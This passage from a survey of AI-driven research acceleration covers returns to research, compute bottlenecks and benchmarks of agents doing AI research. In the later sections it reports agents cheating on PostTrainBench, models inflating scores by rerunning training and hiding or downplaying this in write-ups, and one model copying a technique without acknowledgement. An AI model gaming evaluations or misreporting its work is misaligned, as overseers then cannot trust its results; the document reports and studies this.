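Chan and colleagues also point out that companies were rapidly adding compute throughout the period the estimates cover, and that some software improvements help only in very large training runs. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from the added compute, in which case r would be lower once compute stopped growing. In an appendix, Ho and Whitfill roughly correct for the need for experiments, which cuts each of their estimates by a factor of three and puts them all below 1. The headline figures of 1.2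 to 1.9 apply only if compute doesn't limit research, and how far it does is a separate dispute.

### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast an explosion might go. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate becomes ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software is reducing the compute needed for training. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months in total. By that point, a year's worth of software progress at the 2026 pace would take about five weeks.

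The arithmetic is right, but one input looks doubtful. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would contribute more as others were added. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is sound even where the separate values of λ and β are not. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23, which is still very fast.

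The tenfold figure is also for software progress alone. Like AI 2027, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software and compute each supply half of AI progress, so overall progress would be only about five times as fast. Nine doublings would make software about 500 times as efficient, so the estimate requires at least that much room for improvement.

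### What shape could an explosion take?

In the top row of the table above, the intervals (12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 and so on) never add up to more than about 58 months, however many there are. Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite in just under five years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen, but he asks which feature of the model produces it.

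Ord questions the assumption that improvements feed back continuously. In practice, an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation makes a finite improvement, so the total improvement over that period is also finite.

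For example, suppose that every generation takes six months, and that successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time halves at each step, from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. An observer who fitted the usual model to these figures would predict a singularity, but after two years efficiency has risen about 33,000-fold, which is still finite. Ord concludes that growth faster than any exponential, yet without a singularity, is the normal result of a strong feedback loop. A singularity would require generation times to shrink quickly towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but the harness is a small part of what makes it good at research, so those gains would soon run out. Better methods for the first stage of training take months to put to use, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment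 can take decades.

Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases. Progress starts out exponential, at a rate that human researchers set. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off as the software approaches some limit. Acceleration in the sense of the fourth rung would occur only in the second phase. That is not very reassuring, because a loop that made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating would still produce a decade of progress every year.

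### Too many researchers at once

With a λ of 1, a million times as many researchers make progress a million times as fast. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no such rule can hold without limit. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify an improvement, put it in place and test it, and the next improvement depends on the result.

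AI research has the same problem in two forms. Some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let more experiments run at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they find. AIs doing research have some advantages here, since a new copy starts out knowing everything the others know. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

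Trammell therefore adds a quantity that the usual models lack, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at the same time. Examples include a good simulator of the factory and software that coordinates a team of agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the rule for r still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly than AI software, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. On this account, an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, and objects mainly to forecasts of its timing that rest on r alone.

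He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see at what size extra agents stop helping. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run a similar test that varied spending instead of the number of agents. It had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding more at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence for a general pattern, but they fit the idea that agents soon use up the easy discoveries.

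### When people still do part of the work

Everything so far assumes full automation, which no company had reached by late 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues, including Trammell and Whitfill, drop that assumption in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff, training compute or any other outside input. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it doesn't require AI to do all the work.

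They follow one gain around the loop. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, these make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If the product of the three elasticities is above 1, each pass around the loop produces a larger gain than the one before, and the loop sustains itself. If it is below 1, the gains shrink.

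For the first link, they use a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

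They judged that AI had not yet reached this threshold. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while meeting the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold gain over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain in people's output also overstates the gain in research effort, which depends on chips as well.

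This margin depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold a year. In the same formula, that rate lowers the threshold from 15% to about 9%, which equals the upper estimate of what AI already delivers. A tenfold yearly gain, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, would lower it to about 7%. That upper estimate of what AI delivers is also an average over more than a year. If the last doubling of productivity had come within the final four points, the recent rate would have been about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect of each point has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. So their calculation can't show that the loop was safely below the threshold in 2026. It does show which measurements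 would settle the question, but AI companies hold most of the data.

The simple model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible, and so separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability) from the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks (efficiency). In this version, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread too thinly over a growing number of tasks.

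Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must be above 1. He gets 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate relies on AI's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR found that this had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. His calculation assumes that the hard parts of AI research are hard because they take a long time, and that their lengths are distributed like those of METR's 96 test tasks. But choosing a good research question may take an expert only ten minutes and still be hard for an AI, so the capability figure could easily be too optimistic.

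Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. Efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

### Would r stay the same?

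An explosion has to last for many doublings, and we have no good reason to expect r to stay constant for that long. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computers and physics limit how efficient software can become. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

A gradual decline in r would change the outcome a great deal. In the earlier example, r was 1.5 and the first doubling took 12 months. If r instead started at 1.5 and fell by 0.1 after each doubling, the first seven doublings would take 12, 9.5, 7.8, 6.7, 5.9, 5.6 and 5.6 months, and later ones would take longer. The pace of progress would peak at a little over twice its starting level. With r fixed at 1.5, the pace would be ten times its starting level after four and a half years, about the time those seven doublings take. The two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart in the first two years.

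Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model-building more than others. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI can make only one of them cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most become twice as fast. Acceleration that starts in areas like these would stall unless AI learned to improve the rest. The acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI improving rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code, and much more slowly at others.

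On the other hand, r could rise. The estimates mostly leave out later rounds of training and better tools for agents. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If one outstanding researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, gains in ability would add more to research than the estimates include.

More generally, Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because whether growth ends in one depends on the whole future course of the feedback. A return above 1 this year is only limited evidence for an explosion. He recommends also tracking how the return is changing and how much shorter the generation time could become. Companies could report the generation time directly.

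## Could computing power, data or time hold it back?

The rule that r must be above 1 accounts only for research labour and the growing difficulty of the work. Researchers also need chips for experiments, data to train models on, and time for training to finish. Some of their tasks may also take much longer to automate than the rest. Any of these could become a bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others hardly helps.

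### Chips for experiments

Suppose a company automates its research and gets a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips. Each researcher then has less than a thousandth as much compute for experiments as before, because the AI researchers also run on chips. Progress can still speed up if researchers can replace some experiments with thinking, for instance by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones.

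Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it per unit of the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and drivers, since a firm with ten taxis has no use for a thousand drivers.

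Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine compute and labour in a standard formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, and F is the resulting research effort, which replaces E in the earlier equation. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

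| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the bottom row, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the research effort. If σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires improvements to get easier to find as they accumulate. If they did, a fixed human staff could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If σ is above 1, the shortage of chips stops mattering in the long run and the earlier rule for r still applies.

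When σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because only the part of the work done by labour grows. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model of this kind, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. In that model, r must be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, is just above this threshold, and their estimate for computer vision, 1.26, is below it.

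### What companies' spending shows

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily use chips in place of people, they should have shifted their budgets towards chips. Whitfill and Wu tested this with 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each 1% that compute became cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee (σ = 2.58), so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

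Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different assumption about what researchers need. Results from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one, so research may depend on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs. They measure this by dividing research compute by training compute.

This reverses the price trend. If the price of computation halves while the largest training run becomes ten times bigger, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. In the data, such experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. People who spend a growing share on something as its price rises usually can't do without it. The estimate of σ under this view is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers without extra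 experiments would add nothing.

Whether a shortage of computing power would hold back self-improvement depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they must, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage. They let researchers do more experiments with each chip, but they also make the largest model more powerful by the same factor, and researchers then need experiments on that scale.

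The spending data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated chip prices another way. All the data also come from companies staffed by people, none of which had anything like a thousandfold increase in labour.

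Chan and colleagues leave the question open, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed reduction in experiment size raises the ceiling without removing it. To get past the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep learning from ever smaller experiments.

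### Gains that appear only at large scale

Limited compute could also slow progress by capping the size of training runs. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save proportionally more compute in a large run than in a small one. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, supposes that a design called mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A company that enlarged its runs would record rising efficiency even if nobody discovered anything new, and this part of its progress would end when the runs stopped growing.

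*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much past progress was of this kind. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its innovations and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for others, such as better data, still left the total below a hundredfold.

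They next trained two designs at a range of sizes, the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, and the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, its advantage grows to 352-fold. Dividing compute better between larger models and more text multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two size-dependent changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for.

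This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the starting point. As training runs grow, mixture-of-experts Transformers become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, so by that comparison there is no yearly progress. This supports the warning from Chan and colleagues that r would be lower for a company whose compute had stopped growing. Such a company might also miss good ideas, because some look useless in small tests.

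However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the period they studied ends before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Davidson accepts that scale dependence counts against a software intelligence explosion, but thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

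There is also evidence of rapid gains at a fixed, small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so this gain can't come from the switch to Transformers that dominates Gundlach and colleagues' total, and the target stayed the same. Researchers may still have needed large experiments to find some of the improvements.

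The historical record makes it hard to separate the two causes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that compute and the length of task AI can complete have both grown exponentially since 2019. Their forecasting model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, so the model is not evidence against one.

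Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can improve its models without much larger training runs and still use many chips to discover how. This weakens the case that training runs must keep growing, but it supports the concern that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress back.

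Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers make it worthwhile to buy more compute for them, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to below half. If so, a company whose supply of chips stopped growing would lose much of the acceleration.

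### Tasks that AI can't do

Amdahl's law gives the limit that unautomated work places on the overall speedup. If a share s of the work can't go any faster and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole goes 1/(s + (1−s)/k) times faster. If s is 10% and AI makes the other 90% ten times faster, research as a whole goes 5.3 times faster. If AI makes that 90% a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is 9.2 times, and the work left to people takes up 92% of the time. With s at 10%, the overall speedup stays below tenfold however fast the AI becomes.

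But the limit rises as the unautomated share shrinks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. In their economic model, advances in one field of research help the others, and rising output pays for more research. A simple simulation based on trends in AI reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

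Their result covers hardware and the wider economy as well as software, so it doesn't show that one company could cause an explosion with the chips it has. It also depends on the speed of automation. At the pace that Tadepalli estimated from AI's time horizon, the unautomated share would fall from 10% to 1% in about eleven months, raising Amdahl's ceiling from tenfold to a hundredfold. But the last tasks might take longer because they need judgement that nobody knows how to train, and Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

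People may also keep some tasks on purpose. Kaplan wrote that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If staff have to understand and approve each new model before it helps to build the next, the time they take limits the overall speedup, by Amdahl's law, and better AI alone can't remove that limit. Competition would press companies to shorten the review.

### Waiting for training to finish

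Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. Its steps have to happen in order, so extra chips shorten it only up to a point. If every generation of AI required a new three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year. If each were twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise sixteenfold a year. That is well above the rate in 2026, but progress would accelerate further only if the gain from each generation grew.

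More efficient algorithms can shorten training runs. If they became ten times as efficient, a company could reproduce its current model in about nine days instead of three months. But training a model with ten times the effective compute would still take three months on the same chips. The company would have to choose between shorter training runs and larger increases in effective compute, or combine some of each.

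It can also keep improving an existing model in later rounds of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the same index and o3 scored 149. These comparisons are rough because the evaluation settings differed. Later training also takes time and compute, and Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far this approach can go.

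### Data, and fields where answers come slowly

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 this supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Expert demonstrations may not fill the gap, since people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In coding and mathematics, models can produce their own training data, because a computer can run the program or check the answer. Each attempt may take only minutes, and the supply of problems is large. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, is expensive and gives an ambiguous result. A clinical trial can take years. A faster AI could propose more experiments, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

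AI research falls between these cases. Agents can quickly test whether a change makes a small model train faster, and learn from the result. It takes much longer to find out whether the change helps in a full-size run, or whether a research direction was worth pursuing, so training data for research judgement may remain scarce. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress has consisted of getting more out of the same data. If that continues, better methods would partly relieve the shortage.

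### Stop or delay?

A shortage of experiments is the most plausible reason a software intelligence explosion might never happen. If compute and labour are strong complements, and useful experiments must grow with the largest models, automating research would bring only a limited speedup until more chips were available. But the supply of chips would keep growing. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. AI could also help to design better chips and earn the money to buy them. The explosion might still occur, but over the years it takes to build factories and power supplies.

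If chips and labour are better substitutes than that, scarce compute would only cause a delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would postpone the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, an AI company uses 64% of its compute for this research before the cap. They already expect an explosion, so their estimate is of little use to someone who doubts there will be one.

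Unautomated tasks would prevent an explosion only if they remained a substantial share of the work. A tenfold speedup would fit five years of research into six months, so even a permanent human share slightly below 10% could allow an explosion. Training time rules out infinite growth but not several large steps a year, especially if later training keeps improving models as much as it has. A lack of data would probably make the acceleration uneven, with AI research and mathematics moving far ahead of medicine and other fields that depend on slow experiments.

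## How much AI research can AI systems do alone?

By late 2026, AI systems could beat skilled people at improving results on a metric chosen in advance. They did worse the more of the research they had to do themselves. When agents had to answer an open research question from scratch, experts on that question rejected the results.

### Raising a fixed score

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program. Another program runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next proposals. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made one piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time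 by 1%. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so AI was improving AI, though only slightly. These figures imply that the code took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with the University of British Columbia in 2025, keeps a growing collection of coding agents that write altered versions of themselves. It tests the new agents on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source software, and builds on the ones that work. The share of bugs fixed rose from 20% to 50%. The agents rewrote only their harness, which includes their tools for viewing and editing files, and the language model inside them never changed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that parts of the search procedure also stayed fixed.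 An agent that gets better at repairing other people's code may also get better at rewriting its own, so the process is partly recursive. But Ord expects the gains from rewriting a harness to run out soon.

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times, so in eleven months Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it. This comparison is more useful than the size of the speedup, which depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't show that real training would become 52 times faster.

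AI systems also got better at repeating other people's research. In CORE-Bench, an AI is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time, offers a longer human record for comparison. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses the contest to distinguish deep ideas from shallow ones. One of the deep ideas was Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's numbers during training, which human researchers introduced in October 2024. Muon alone cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI has also produced impressive speedups elsewhere, but of a different kind. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover made a piece of code used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold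 over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

Kirgis and colleagues list a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline on NanoGPT. But in METR's NanoGPT test, people kept finding improvements after the agents had stalled. These results don't necessarily conflict, because agents can beat a human record and still fall behind as people make further improvements.

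### Open problems with a score attached

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that also left the method open. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The expected results ranged from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Researchers measured how much of that gap a method recovered.

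Two human researchers took roughly a week to recover about 23% of the performance gap between a weak model and a properly trained strong model. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%. For example, if the weak model answered 60% of questions correctly and the properly trained strong model 80%, the humans would have brought the strong model to about 65% and the agents to just over 79%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings.

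The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, so the comparison wasn't between equal amounts of work. The agents' compute cost only $18,000, or a little over $22 an hour. A more serious problem than the unequal hours is that the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Methods tuned to one score often do worse elsewhere because part of their success comes from quirks of the test. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

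PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Rank and colleagues published in 2026, tests AI agents on a job that AI companies do for every model. An agent receives a small language model that has only learned to predict text, and has ten hours on one chip to train it to do well on a particular test. The agent must find its own data and methods. The best agent's models scored about 23% on average, against 51% for versions that the models' makers had trained. But on one narrow test, of using software tools, an agent's model scored 89% and the official version 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. The agents had far less computing time than the companies, but their goal was easier, because they only had to prepare a model for one test while the companies were training general assistants.

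OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with this kind of training on a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention this help.

### Choosing the question and judging the answer

Sakana AI's AI Scientist attempts the whole research process, from thinking of an idea to writing and reviewing the paper. *Nature* published the work on 26 March 2026. In an earlier trial, the team submitted three of the system's papers to blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, an AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops accept less developed work than the main conferences. Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a conference on language research, but people helped prepare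 the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that a paper's acceptance proves much. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted.

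Anthropic tested a smaller piece of judgement, the choice of what to do next. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

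But these were moments when people had chosen badly. In a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. At those rates, always following Mythos Preview instead of the researcher would improve results only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's moves were bad. The improvement between models is more encouraging, although with 129 moments, chance could explain much of it.

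*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. For the human comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

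Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seems to copy older techniques. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

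SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score, using a partial copy of the technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Even Fable 5, when given the full paper, fell short of the original score. This counts against the view that AI lacks only ideas, because turning a published idea into a working method still required many decisions that the paper didn't settle, and the models made some of them badly. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models would have a year earlier.

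Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and a further budget for chips, and asked it to write a publishable paper on each question. The original authors gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Beforehand, the median forecast among twelve of the study's co-authors was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept".

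The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the eleven people who answered a question about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The research itself failed for less technical reasons. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the first results were poor. Because they started with their most ambitious idea, each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal workings, then concluded that no such signal could help. The original author who graded its work called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half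 of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which spotted many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, they didn't hide or misrepresent their results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

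Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own favoured answers to the questions. But these two facts alone are unlikely to have reduced publishable papers to scores of 1 and 2, because the AI reviewers had independently found many faults.

Later models still fall short. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

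### Why a given score makes research easier

An agent can make up for poor judgement if it can score its ideas quickly and reliably. If each test takes ten minutes, it can try about a thousand ideas in a week, and most of them can be bad. If each test takes two days, it can try only three and has to choose them well. In open-ended research, somebody must also decide what to measure. An agent that chooses a misleading measure can appear to make progress for days without learning anything useful.

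Training probably widens the difference, because reinforcement learning can score programming and mathematics far more reliably than the choice of research directions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, where models worked without external tools, a kind of work that recent training hadn't focused on. However, the data for that benchmark were too sparse to rule out a change.

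One possible remedy is to train agents on the verdicts of AI reviewers, but this requires reviewers that can recognise good research as well as bad. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used mostly rejected the drafts, but none of the drafts were good, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. Hong's results are not promising either, because the models preferred their own output to better human work.

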